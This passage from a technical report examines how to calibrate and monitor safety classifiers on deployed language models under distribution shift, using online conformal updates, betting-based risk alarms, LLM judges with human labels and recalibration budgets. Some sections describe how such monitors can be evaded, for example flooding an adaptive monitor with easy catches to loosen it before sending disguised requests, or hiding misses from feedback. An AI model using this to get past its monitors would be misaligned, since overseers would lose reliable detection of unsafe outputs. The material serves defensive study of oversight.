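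### Weighting past prompts by similarity

The online update adjusts how cautious the system is, but the operator still has to choose which past scores to use. Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested whether scores from similar prompts help, using a method they call *PromptShift-CRC*. After each answer, the system receives the answer's risk on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the text is toxic. Before each answer, the system sets a ceiling that the risk should exceed only 10% of the time. An answer whose risk is above the ceiling is a *violation*. If the ceiling is above 0.5, the system intervenes, for example by abstaining or asking for a review. A lower ceiling is better because it leads to fewer interventions, provided that no more than 10% of answers are violations.

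PromptShift-CRC sets the ceiling in four steps:

1. It converts prompts into embeddings and weights each past prompt by exp(−d²/h²), where d is its distance from the current prompt and h sets how fast the weight declines. With h = 1, a prompt at distance 0.5 gets about seven times the weight of one at distance 1.5.
2. It calculates the weighted average distance. If this is large, the current prompt is unlike the past ones, and the method shifts weight from similar prompts to the most recent ones.
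3. It sets the ceiling so that past scores above it have a total weight of about αₜ, with a correction that makes the ceiling higher when a few prompts dominate.
4. After the answer, it updates αₜ by the rule of Gibbs and Candès.

Opoku and Banahene prove that the long-run bound holds for any weights. The proof uses only the arithmetic of the update and the facts that no violations occur when the level is below zero and that every case is a violation when the level is above 1. None of this depends on the weights, so a method that based each ceiling on a single past prompt chosen at random would satisfy the same bound. Reaching the long-run target is therefore no evidence that a weighting scheme is good.

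To compare schemes, the researchers measured violations just after each shift, usually in the first 150 cases. They also recorded the average ceiling, since any method can reduce violations by raising its ceilings. The main baseline gives equal weight to all scores in a recent window and uses the same online update. In its *matched* version, the window is as long as the recent period that PromptShift-CRC falls back on. The researchers also ran the baseline with five window lengths and plotted violations against the average ceiling. This curve, called the *frontier*, shows what simple windows can achieve.

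### What the weights added

The researchers created five kinds of synthetic stream and ran each with 30 random seeds. They also recorded real model outputs on three benchmarks and arranged them in blocks to simulate abrupt shifts:

- 2,565 MMLU questions answered by Qwen2.5-1.5B, grouped by subject
- 817 TruthfulQA questions answered by the same model, grouped by category
- 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts continued by GPT-2, grouped by how toxic the prompt was.

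The table gives violation rates for the synthetic streams and for RealToxicityPrompts. The target is 10%.

| Method | Synthetic, whole stream | Synthetic, after shifts | Synthetic, worst 120 cases | Toxicity, whole stream | Toxicity, after shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | 66.6% | 80.2% | 98.6% | 13.3% | 14.4% |
| Recent window, no online update | 14.6% | 31.1% | 52.4% | 9.9% | 11.4% |
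| Matched window with update | 9.9% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.9% | 9.0% | 18.6% | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| DtACI | 9.1% | 7.9% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Quantile tracking | 10.9% | 13.8% | 23.1% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

Every method with an online update met the long-run target to within the theoretical bound. The update made the largest difference after shifts. On the synthetic streams, removing it raised PromptShift-CRC's violation rate in those periods from 9.0% to 21.4%.

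The similarity weights added very little. In every setting, PromptShift-CRC's average violation rate after shifts was within 0.55 percentage points of the frontier. It beat the matched window by about half a percentage point on RealToxicityPrompts, but a longer simple window did at least as well.

DtACI matched or beat PromptShift-CRC in most settings when the researchers compared both with the frontier. Its advantage was clearest on the synthetic streams, where it had fewer violations and lower ceilings. On RealToxicityPrompts, DtACI had slightly more violations after shifts and slightly higher ceilings than PromptShift-CRC, but it scored better against the frontier. This is because the short windows on that benchmark also had high ceilings and more violations, so the frontier is easier to beat for methods with high ceilings.

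Tests on MMLU and TruthfulQA could not reveal much difference between the methods. The median risk on MMLU varied from 0.10 to 0.55 between subject groups, but the 90th percentile, which determines the ceiling, stayed between 0.955 and 0.980. On TruthfulQA, the 90th percentile was 1.000. All the methods therefore set ceilings near 1 and intervened on at least 99.9% of questions.

RealToxicityPrompts was a better test, because the 90th percentile rose from 0.004 for the least toxic quarter of prompts to 0.583 for the most toxic. But the embeddings hardly distinguished between these groups. For a prompt from the most toxic quarter, past prompts from the same quarter got only 1.03 times the weight of the others. The effective sample size was 727 out of 768, so the weights were almost equal.

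Opoku and Banahene then made the weights decline faster with distance, which reduced the effective sample size to 67. They also repeated each kind of prompt several times in the stream, so that relevant examples were always available. Neither change gave a consistent improvement. Of 146 comparisons with the frontier, two met their standard for a benefit, fewer than the about three expected by chance.

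Distance from past prompts also predicted violations poorly, with a ROC-AUC of only 0.51 on MMLU and 0.43 on RealToxicityPrompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% of prompts least like the past ones had fewer violations than the rest. As in Leong's tests, unfamiliar prompts were not necessarily riskier.

PromptShift-CRC's remaining advantage is that the operator does not have to choose a window length. The shortest window did best on the synthetic streams and the longest did best on RealToxicityPrompts. PromptShift-CRC always did better than the worst of the five windows, but it was usually near the middle of their range.

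These experiments used three small models, and the standard errors for real outputs reflect only the variation from reordering the same items. Features that capture risk better than general-purpose embeddings might still help.

### Harmful stretches within the average

Controlling the long-run average violation rate does not prevent violations from clustering in time. In the synthetic streams, PromptShift-CRC had a violation rate of 9.9% overall but 18.6% in its worst stretch of 120 cases. Some of this clustering is due to chance. On RealToxicityPrompts, the rate in its worst short stretch averaged 18.9% even when the prompts were in random order, compared with 20.4% with abrupt shifts.

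A larger problem is that a long run without misses makes the monitor less strict. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, 800 catches in a row raise the level from 0.10 to 0.50. The monitor can then miss 112 unsafe outputs in a row before the level falls below zero. Even with this run of misses, the miss rate is only 12.3% over all 912 cases and cannot exceed 10.21% over 10,000 cases.

An attacker with many accounts could try to cause this by sending hundreds of crude requests that the monitor easily catches, and then carefully disguised ones. Ordinary changes in traffic could have the same effect.

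A monitor can meet its target average miss rate without distinguishing between cases. One that flags every output while nine unsafe ones arrive, then flags nothing until after the tenth, has a miss rate of 10% without using its scores. In their second paper, Gibbs and Candès discuss an earlier criticism of this kind, that the update can reach its target by alternating between too much and too little caution.

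### False and missing outcomes

The update also depends on learning the outcome of every case. This is harder for a safety monitor than for a stock forecast, because an unsafe output that raises no alarm may go unnoticed. Suppose the operator learns of every catch but only half the misses, and the update keeps known misses at 10% of known unsafe outputs. For every 90 catches, there are then ten known misses and ten unknown ones, so the true miss rate is 20/110, or about 18%, while the operator's records show 10%.

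*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) presents a method that needs less feedback. The method receives the correct answer only when the prediction set contains it, and its guarantee holds even if an attacker adapts to earlier decisions. But the method must still be told each time the set misses the correct answer, so it does not solve the problem of misses that nobody discovers.

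False reports can move the threshold in either direction. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) gives a bound on the long-run error that adds one term for the difference between the number of false misses and false catches, and another for the drift that wrong updates can cause. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but random mistakes produce more false misses than false catches, because catches are far more common than misses. For example, if 5% of reports are wrong at random, the update pushes the true miss rate down to about 5.6%. If 10% are wrong, the monitor ends up flagging almost everything.

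One of their remedies ignores reports that must be false. If the monitor flags everything, it cannot have missed anything, so the method ignores any report of a miss. This stops the threshold from drifting further out of range, and in a test on image classification it restored the target error rate. But the method still accepts every report while the threshold is within its normal range, so an attacker who hides a moderate share of misses could avoid triggering the correction.

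### Local guarantees and limits on the level

DtACI is one way to address harmful stretches. Its theorem bounds how much worse it can perform than the best sequence of levels over any interval of a chosen length, such as 500 cases. The bound loosens if the best level changes a lot during the interval, and it limits the actual error rate only under further assumptions about how smoothly errors respond to the level. Yang and colleagues describe a later method that covers intervals of all lengths at once, and another that controls the error rate separately for the cases on which each threshold was used. The second method rules out alternating between flagging everything and flagging nothing, but it adapted poorly to shift in the simulations of Gibbs and Candès.

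Opoku and Banahene prove a bound on the risk of the next case, but it is relative to the current level, not the budget. The bound also includes a penalty for differences between past and current risks and an allowance for sampling error. At the average effective sample size on MMLU, the allowance for sampling error alone is 11.5 percentage points, more than the 10% budget.

A shorter calibration window can help the threshold adapt faster, because new scores replace old ones sooner. It also makes the threshold noisier, because fewer scores determine it. With 128 recent scores and a 10% level, only about 13 lie beyond the threshold. The mixed results for different window lengths show that no single length suits every stream.

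Capping the level gives more direct protection. The excess misses in any period equal the fall in the level divided by γ. If γ is 0.005 and the level can range from −0.005 to 1.005, there can be up to 202 excess misses. If the operator caps the level at 0.10, the maximum is (0.10 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21. Any 100 consecutive cases can then include at most 31 misses, and no run of misses can be longer than 23. The upper limit on the long-run miss rate still holds, because the cap only makes the monitor stricter. However, the cap causes more false alarms in periods when a higher level would have stayed within the budget.

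Without a lower limit on the level, an attacker who gets 23 unsafe outputs through in a row can make the monitor flag everything, and it then takes 207 catches to bring the level back to 0.10. Keeping the level above 0.02, for example, would prevent this. But if the miss rate at 0.02 is above 10%, the monitor can no longer become stricter, and the long-run guarantee fails.

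## Detecting a rise in risk from a few human labels

An operator can have people label a small random sample of current traffic and test whether the risk has risen above a limit. This requires fewer labels than online updates, which need the outcome of almost every case. It can also show whether a shift is harmful, which detectors that use only queries or scores cannot do.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test of this kind. Before deployment, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's risk from labelled cases. After deployment, the operator calculates a lower confidence bound on the current risk and updates it as new labels arrive. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. An operator with a fixed risk budget, such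 as 3% missed detections, can compare the lower bound with that budget instead.

Shifts that do not raise the risk should rarely set off this alarm, however different the new inputs look. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested whether a classifier's error rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits sideways or up and down consistently set off the alarm, though this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the 5 points they tolerated.

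### Why ordinary tests raise too many false alarms

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm for a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. If an operator tests each week's labels separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Testing all the labels collected so far makes the chance of a false alarm grow more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but the chance still grows. If the risk is exactly at the limit, an ordinary test repeated forever is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard lower bound that should fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked once, but its failure rate quickly passed 10% when they checked continuously.

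The operator could divide the 10% among the checks. For example, the first check could get 61% of the allowance and each later check a smaller share, with 0.6% for the tenth. This controls false alarms but makes the later checks very conservative. In the same simulation, a bound based on betting was tighter than the one based on dividing the allowance at every sample size.

### Betting against the risk limit

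In a betting test, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the risk is above the limit α. After each labelled case, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + s × (loss − α),

where s is the stake. The gambler can change the stake after every case, but only on the basis of earlier cases, and it must stay between 0 and 1/α so that the wealth never becomes negative.

Suppose the limit on missed detections is 10% and the stake is always 2. Each miss multiplies the wealth by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and each catch multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the true miss rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. If the miss rate is lower, the gambler loses on average.

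*Ville's inequality* states that a gambler who starts with 1 and cannot expect to gain has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could expect to gain by stopping at 20. An operator who raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ therefore has at most a probability δ of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often they check.

If the monitor misses four of the first eight unsafe outputs, the wealth is 2.8⁴ × 0.8⁴ = 25.2, so the alarm goes off by the eighth output. If it misses two of the first 20, which is the permitted rate, the wealth is 2.8² × 0.8¹⁸ = 0.14.

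The same bets give a lower confidence bound on the risk. The operator runs a separate bet against each possible value and rules out every value for which the wealth has reached 1/δ. The bound is the lowest remaining value. A series of such bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ is called a *confidence sequence*.

### How long detection takes

In the first section's example, the miss rate rose from 2.9% to 7.4% when a rare kind of request became more common. With a 3% limit, a 5% false alarm probability and the best possible stake, detecting this rise takes at least 126 unsafe cases on average. Detecting a rise to only 4% takes at least 1,900. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in risk grows. In practice detection takes longer, because the operator does not know the new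 miss rate and has to learn a good stake from the data.

A late shift also takes longer to detect if the gambler has been losing money before it. After 200 unsafe cases at a miss rate of 2.9%, the same stake typically leaves a wealth of about 0.02. If the miss rate then rises to 7.4%, the wealth takes about 280 cases to reach 20, instead of 126.

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) set the stake from the average loss so far and stop betting while that average is below the risk limit. This prevents most of the betting losses, but old cases can keep the average low after the risk has risen. They therefore also use a sliding window of recent cases, which speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely. Dropping old bets from the wealth amounts to restarting the test, so the limit on the probability of ever raising a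 false alarm no longer applies.

An operator can restart the test by accepting a weaker guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when any test's wealth reaches 1/δ. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ cases, which is only 20 for δ = 5%. Raising the wealth threshold to 20,000 guarantees an average of at least 20,000 cases, but a test that starts exactly when the miss rate rises to 7.4% then needs more than 400 unsafe cases to reach the threshold.

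The two papers also test different things when the risk keeps changing. Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average risk since monitoring began. Suppose the limit is 5% and the miss rate is 2.9% for the first 1,000 cases, then rises to 7.4%. The average does not pass the limit for another 875 cases. Timans and colleagues test whether the risk has been above the limit at any time, so in principle their alarm can come sooner. Their method needs a label after every step, or a small labelled batch, while Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late or for only some cases.

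Timans and colleagues run the test for many candidate thresholds at once and discard each one that sets off an alarm. If none are left, changing the threshold cannot solve the problem, and the operator needs a better model. The limit on false alarms applies to each threshold separately, and a threshold that has not yet set off an alarm may still be unsafe. Choosing a new threshold takes more labels, and the next section covers how many.

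In experiments on images and on data from a ship's gas turbine, an alarm based simply on the average observed loss raised too many false alarms. The betting test kept false alarms within the 10% limit and detected the rise in risk faster than the other methods with that guarantee.

### Weighted conformal test martingales

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, bet against a different hypothesis, that nothing has changed. Their method scores each labelled case by how far the model's prediction was from the truth, then calculates the share of calibration cases with a higher score. Under the hypothesis, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After a shift that makes the model less accurate, small shares become more common. A gambler who expects this can place bets that multiply the wealth by 1.5 minus the share, which gives 1.4 for a share of 0.1 and 0.6 for a share of 0.9.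 The resulting wealth process is a *conformal test martingale*.

An unweighted martingale can set off an alarm after any shift, even one that makes the model more accurate. Prinster and colleagues therefore weight the calibration cases by estimated density ratios. If only the mix of inputs changes and the weights are right, the shares remain evenly spread and an alarm is unlikely. An alarm then means either a concept shift or weights that fail to correct for the change in inputs, for example because the new inputs are unlike anything in the calibration data.

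To distinguish concept shift from a covariate shift too extreme to correct, the method uses a second martingale that depends only on the inputs and needs no labels. If both martingales react, the method diagnoses covariate shift. If only the main one reacts, it diagnoses concept shift. The main martingale needs the true label of every case it scores.

Prinster and colleagues compared the martingale with Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests on three datasets where they had introduced a concept shift. The table gives the average detection delay, measured in cases. The single tests were limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the restarted tests had an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms.

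| Dataset | Martingale | Test of the error rate | Martingale, restarted | Test of the error rate, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was more than three times as fast in the single tests, but with restarts it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. It can be fast because it uses the size of each error, while the other test records only whether the error was too large. But it tests for change rather than a breach of the budget, so it could also react to a concept shift that reduced errors. For language models, the density ratios are also a difficulty, because Leong's estimates from embeddings collapsed for three of four safety classifiers.

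### Combining a judge with human labels

Human labels are expensive, but a second language model can act as a judge and label thousands of answers cheaply. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few human labels to correct the judge's bias. At each time step, they estimate the risk as

η × (judge's average loss on cases without human labels) + (human average loss on labelled cases) − η × (judge's average loss on those labelled cases),

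where η controls how much the estimate relies on the judge.

For example, suppose a judge rates 6% of 10,000 answers unsafe. People label another 500 answers and find 4% unsafe, while the judge rates 7% of those 500 unsafe. With η = 1, the estimate is 6% + 4% − 7% = 3%.

If both groups of cases are random draws from the same traffic, the judge's two averages cancel in expectation. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any η and any judge, however inaccurate. A judge whose verdicts correlate well with the human ones makes the estimate more precise, because the subtraction then removes much of the chance variation.

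The method averages these estimates over time, calculates a lower confidence bound that holds at every step, and uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule to decide when to raise the alarm. The limit on false alarms holds only if every step has at least one human label and the operator chooses η from earlier data only. A larger η widens the range of possible estimates, which loosens the bound, so the judge speeds up detection only if it reduces the variance enough to make up for this.

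### Harder questions from step 200

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from five benchmarks, including MMLU. Each step had one question with a human label and 15 without. The judge also answered each question, and the method counted an error when the small model's answer differed from the judge's. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions, chosen because a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got them wrong.

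The average risk since the start passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone, and at about step 500 with a judge. The next table shows how much the alarm's timing depended on the judge.

| Judge | Alarm with η = 1 | Alarm with η tuned on recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
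| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

Using GPT-4.1 as the judge cut the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 170. The weakest judge barely shortened the delay with η fixed at 1. In a similar experiment on images, a weak judge with a fixed η could even lengthen the delay, while tuning η brought it back to about what it was with human labels alone. In another image test, a method that used no human labels raised no alarm.

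Using GPT-4.1 as the judge saved a modest number of human labels, about 80, and took about 7,200 verdicts. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, with 20 percentage points assigned to the deployment data. By their approximate formula for a constant shift, reducing those 20 points to 5 would nearly double the detection delay. Benchmark questions have agreed answers, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when the judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

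### When the judge drifts with the queries

A change in queries can make the judge less accurate just as the risk is rising. Suppose that, in the earlier example, users adopt slang that the judge does not recognise. The true share of unsafe answers rises to 10%, but the judge still rates 6% unsafe. If the operator keeps subtracting 3 points based on the old labels, the estimate stays at 3%. In a fresh sample, people label 10% of answers unsafe and the judge 6%, so the operator adds 4 points instead and the estimate becomes 10%. The human labels must therefore be as recent as the judge's verdicts. Fresh labels remove the bias, but the estimate becomes less precise as the judge and the labellers disagree more often.

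Safety judges are likely to show such drift. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judges on 6,442 samples with human-verified labels and reports that they perform worse when rating outputs from models and defences other than those used to validate them. A change in safety policy causes a similar problem. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judges in five languages and found that they mostly applied their default standard of what is unsafe, even when their instructions set a different policy.

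Some tests do not work under this kind of drift. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses a judge to compare two models and assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers. *Who Drifted* (2026) aims to determine whether the system or its judge has changed.

### When the human labels are not a random sample

Operators often have people label only the most suspicious outputs, but then the judge's two averages no longer cancel. Suppose a judge rates 6% of outputs unsafe, and 50% of those and 1% of the rest are actually unsafe. The true unsafe share is 0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 1% = 3.9%. If people label only outputs that the judge rated unsafe, the formula with η = 1 gives an estimate of 6% + 50% − 100% = −44%.

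The operator can label suspicious cases more often and weight each label by one over the probability that its case was selected, as Davidov and colleagues did for prompts. In the example, this brings the estimate back to 3.9% on average. But the operator has to know these probabilities, and every case must have some chance of selection. User reports do not meet these conditions, because nobody knows how likely a given harm is to be reported. Weighting would also need a different confidence bound, since the one from Zhang and colleagues assumes unweighted random samples. Large weights would also delay the alarm.

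Labeling delays can bias a random sample too. If reviewers settle easy cases in a day and difficult ones in a month, easy cases will be overrepresented among the labels available at any time. Waiting until every case in a batch has a label avoids this bias but postpones the alarm.

### Harms too rare to sample

When harms are rare, most randomly chosen cases are harmless, and labeling them adds little evidence. The table gives the smallest average number of random labels needed to detect a doubling of the harm rate, with the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 5%. These figures apply when the test starts at the moment of the shift and uses the best stake.

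| Share of harmful outputs | Labels needed | Time at 100 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3% to 6% | about 250 | 2.5 days |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 7,700 | 11 weeks |
| 0.001% to 0.002% | about 780,000 | 21 years |

A judge helps much less when harms are rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the combined estimate with η = 1. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs, wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and rates unlimited cases. If 20% of outputs are harmful, using the judge reduces the variance by 78% compared with human labels alone. If 1% are harmful, using the judge doubles the variance, because its false flags outnumber the harmful outputs. With the best η for the 1% rate, about 0.3, the judge reduces the variance by 27%.

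Real judges can be much worse than this. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tested three small judges against 194 human labels, and even the best had a false positive rate of 24%. The judges tended to rate an answer dangerous when the model had acknowledged a risk and safely declined to help. At that false positive rate, a judge with η = 1 would increase the variance even if 15% of outputs were harmful and the judge caught all of them.

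An operator can find more harmful cases by labelling mostly outputs that the judge flags. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful and the judge flags 1% of all outputs, including 80% of the harmful ones. Labelling 100 flagged outputs a day would find about eight harmful ones. Only about one in 5,000 of the outputs that the judge passes is harmful, so labelling 100 of those a day would find one roughly every 50 days. Harmful outputs from a new kind of attack that the judge does not recognise would be among those it passes.

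## What periodic recalibration requires

An alarm can alert an operator that a threshold no longer works, but choosing a new threshold requires labels from current traffic. The table compares the methods from the earlier sections, with scheduled recalibration in the last row.

| Method | What must stay the same | Shift it handles | Labels | Guarantee | Weakness in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
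| One fixed threshold | queries, risks and labelling standard | only a change in the share of unsafe cases | once, before deployment | risk within budget, on average or with high probability | a new prompt template raised Qwen3-4B's error rate to 20.3%, with a 10% budget |
| Lower bound on the time to an unsafe answer | prompts and model | none | many answers per prompt, before deployment | miss rate within budget plus a margin | no published test under shift |
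| Reweighting in advance | risk of each query | new mix of familiar queries | old labels, plus unlabelled new queries | full with exact weights, weaker with estimated ones | weights collapsed for three of Leong's four classifiers |
| Alarm on scores | scores of ordinary traffic | detects changed scores but corrects nothing | none | none on the risk | false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on varied harmless prompts |
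| Separate threshold for each role | cases within each role | new mix of roles | once, for every role | a budget for each role | in Rahman and colleagues' test, blocking cut completed tasks from 35.1% to 9.9% |
| Online update | nothing | any, over a long run | outcome of every case, soon afterwards | long-run average error | 18.6% violations in the worst 120 cases, with a 10% target |
| Alarm on labelled risk | sampling method and labelling standard | detects a rise in average risk | a random sample, continuously | a limit on false alarms but not on delay | the alarm came 170 to 250 steps after the risk passed its limit |
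| Scheduled recalibration | traffic, until the next round | any that the new sample reflects | a fresh sample for each round | as for a fixed threshold, until traffic changes again | Qwen3-4B answered 36% of questions instead of 67% |

### How many labels a certificate takes

Suppose the true risk is above α. The chance that n independent cases show no failure is then below (1 − α)ⁿ. If this is at most δ, a sample without failures rules out a risk above α with confidence 1 − δ. The operator therefore needs

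n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With δ = 0.05, this gives 59 cases for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

These numbers are minimums, and a good threshold can easily fail the test. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, a sample of 299 cases will contain at least one miss, and so fail, 78% of the time. Certifying the same limit takes 473 cases if the sample contains one miss and 628 if it contains two.

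Only relevant cases count, and for missed detections those are the unsafe outputs. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, the operator has to label about 29,900 random outputs to find 299 unsafe ones. The operator could instead limit the share of harmful outputs among those the monitor lets through. Every output let through would then count, and certifying a limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 labels. But this saves almost no work, because with 1% of outputs unsafe, that limit corresponds to a miss rate of about 10%, which can be certified directly with only 29 unsafe cases, or about 2,900 random outputs.

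Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested the second kind of limit in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, using 47 combinations of model and dataset. The tasks included content moderation, detecting attacks on AI agents and filtering documents. With a 5% budget and δ = 0.10, they could certify a threshold for only ten combinations. With a 50% budget, they could certify one for 36. For the rest, the system took the cautious action every time, such as blocking every request.

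Across all budgets, 7.8% of Messoudi and Mansar's certified thresholds had error rates above their budget on test data. The figure was 42% when they trusted the model's probabilities and used the budget itself as the threshold, and 52% when they required only that the error rate on calibration data be within the budget, with no safety margin. The calibration and test data came from the same datasets. Messoudi and Mansar note that a shift in the data would require periodic recalibration or some other adaptation.

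Searching among many thresholds can also increase the number of labels needed. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, divided a 10% error allowance equally among 200 candidate thresholds. Certifying a failure rate of at most 10% took 73 cases without a failure instead of 22, and certifying at most 5% took 149 instead of 45. Messoudi and Mansar avoided this increase by testing thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first one that failed, which let each test use the whole allowance.

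### Dividing the error budget among rounds

Each recalibration could certify a bad threshold, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of rounds, as it does in repeated tests. If each of 12 independent rounds in a year has up to a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error that year can reach 46%. To keep the chance for the whole year to at most 5%, the operator can set δ to 0.05/12 in each round. The next table shows how this affects the minimum number of relevant cases.

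| Risk limit | A single round | Each of 12 rounds | Each of 52 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 107 | 136 |
| 1% | 299 | 546 | 692 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,478 | 6,944 |

As rounds become more frequent, the number of relevant cases needed per round grows slowly, but the total grows quickly. For a 1% limit, monthly rounds need at least 6,552 relevant cases a year and weekly rounds need 35,984. Rounds that follow an alarm and second attempts after a failed round also use up part of the allowance δ. If the number of rounds is unknown, round k can use a share of δ/(k(k + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than δ. The twelfth round then needs 801 cases for a 1% limit.

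Conformal risk control does not require this division, because its guarantee covers only the average loss. If the expected loss is within the budget in every round, the average over all rounds is too. Neither approach protects against a shift that begins between rounds.

### Cases that the system selects for itself

A deployed monitor affects which labels the operator gets, because reviewers often check every flagged output but few of the others. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and the monitor flags 90 of them along with 400 harmless ones. Reviewers label all 490 flagged outputs and a random 1% of the other 9,510. On average they find 90 caught unsafe outputs and 0.1 missed ones, so the estimated miss rate is about 0.1%, while the true rate is 10%. Weighting each output in the random sample by 100 corrects this on average, but about nine in ten such samples contain no missed output,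 and the estimate is then zero.

If the monitor stops an answer midway, nobody knows whether the whole answer would have been unsafe. The operator needs to know this to loosen the threshold, because a looser threshold would let some of the blocked answers through. The system can finish a random sample of blocked answers without showing them to users and send them to reviewers. With agents, the operator would have to replay the task in a test environment, because the next step depends on the result of an action that the monitor prevented.

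A controller can also change the mix of cases it receives. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated robots that follow written instructions. At each check, the system compared the actions a model proposed for four wordings of the same instruction. If the actions differed a lot, the robot carried out fewer actions before the next check. The researchers set the threshold for this difference so that 10% of checks should exceed it.

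Checks exceeded the threshold 15.6% of the time on ordinary runs with a fixed schedule and 33.3% of the time on the controller's own runs. The 15.6% rate is already above 10%, possibly because the calibration runs came from different tasks. The further increase to 33.3% appeared within every task, so a different mix of tasks cannot explain it. The researchers attribute the increase to the controller checking more often in situations where the wordings disagree.

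Suppose a robot checks once every eight actions in easy situations and after every action in difficult ones. If 10 of 100 eight-action stretches are difficult, a fixed schedule of one check per stretch produces 10 difficult checks out of 100. The adaptive schedule produces 80 out of 170, or 47%, even though the situations are the same.

Li and colleagues therefore claim the 10% guarantee only for a monitor that checks on a fixed schedule and does not influence the robot. For the adaptive controller, they suggest either recalibrating repeatedly on its own runs until the threshold settles or reweighting the calibration cases, but they tested neither. A chat service that reviews more messages from users with recent alarms would have the same problem. It can avoid this by choosing its calibration cases at random, independently of scores and earlier alarms.

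Reweighting works best when the system causes the shift. In one *Conformal Policy Control* experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated biological design problem and then learned from the results. Without a risk limit, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. The method controlled the risk by comparing each earlier output's probability under the old and new versions of the model, both of which the developer can calculate. But the guarantee holds only on average and assumes that the distribution of inputs stays the same. According to the paper, recalibration may be necessary if it changes.

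The operator cannot calculate users' reactions this way. A stricter monitor may lead people to reword blocked requests, which adds cases close to the threshold. The operator can measure this only by auditing traffic again after the new threshold takes effect.

A sample can also miss the groups that matter most. Zhou and Wang calibrated a detector of AI-generated images on images from four generators and tested it on three others, with an error budget of 20%. The error rate never exceeded the budget when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the budget in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. In a similar test on artificial data, they calibrated a threshold for each known group and used the strictest. Using this threshold in place of labels from the new group reduced the share of runs over a 10% budget from 27% to 1%, but it also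 reduced the share of cases the system answered from 62% to 2%.

### A plan for a hypothetical chat service

All the figures in this plan are invented for illustration. The service gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 1,000 are unsafe before monitoring. The operator wants to miss at most 5% of these, and the current threshold misses 2%, or 20 a day. The plan has six parts:

1. *Random audit.* Reviewers label 1,000 answers a day, which the system selects before the monitor acts so that blocked answers have an equal chance. The labels arrive after two days. The sample contains about ten unsafe answers a day, or 300 a month. At two minutes per answer, reviewing takes about 33 hours a day.
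2. *Input-shift alarm.* Software compares each day's scores with those from the same weekday in earlier weeks. An alarm raises the audit to 4,000 answers a day but does not change the threshold.
3. *Risk alarm.* A betting test on the unsafe answers in the audit checks whether the miss rate is above 5%, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.
4. *Recalibration.* The operator recalibrates every month and after each risk alarm, with an allowance for four extra rounds a year. Each of the 16 rounds has a δ of 0.05/16, or 0.31%. With 300 unsafe cases, the exact binomial bound then permits five misses. The operator chooses the threshold with the fewest alarms that misses no more than five.
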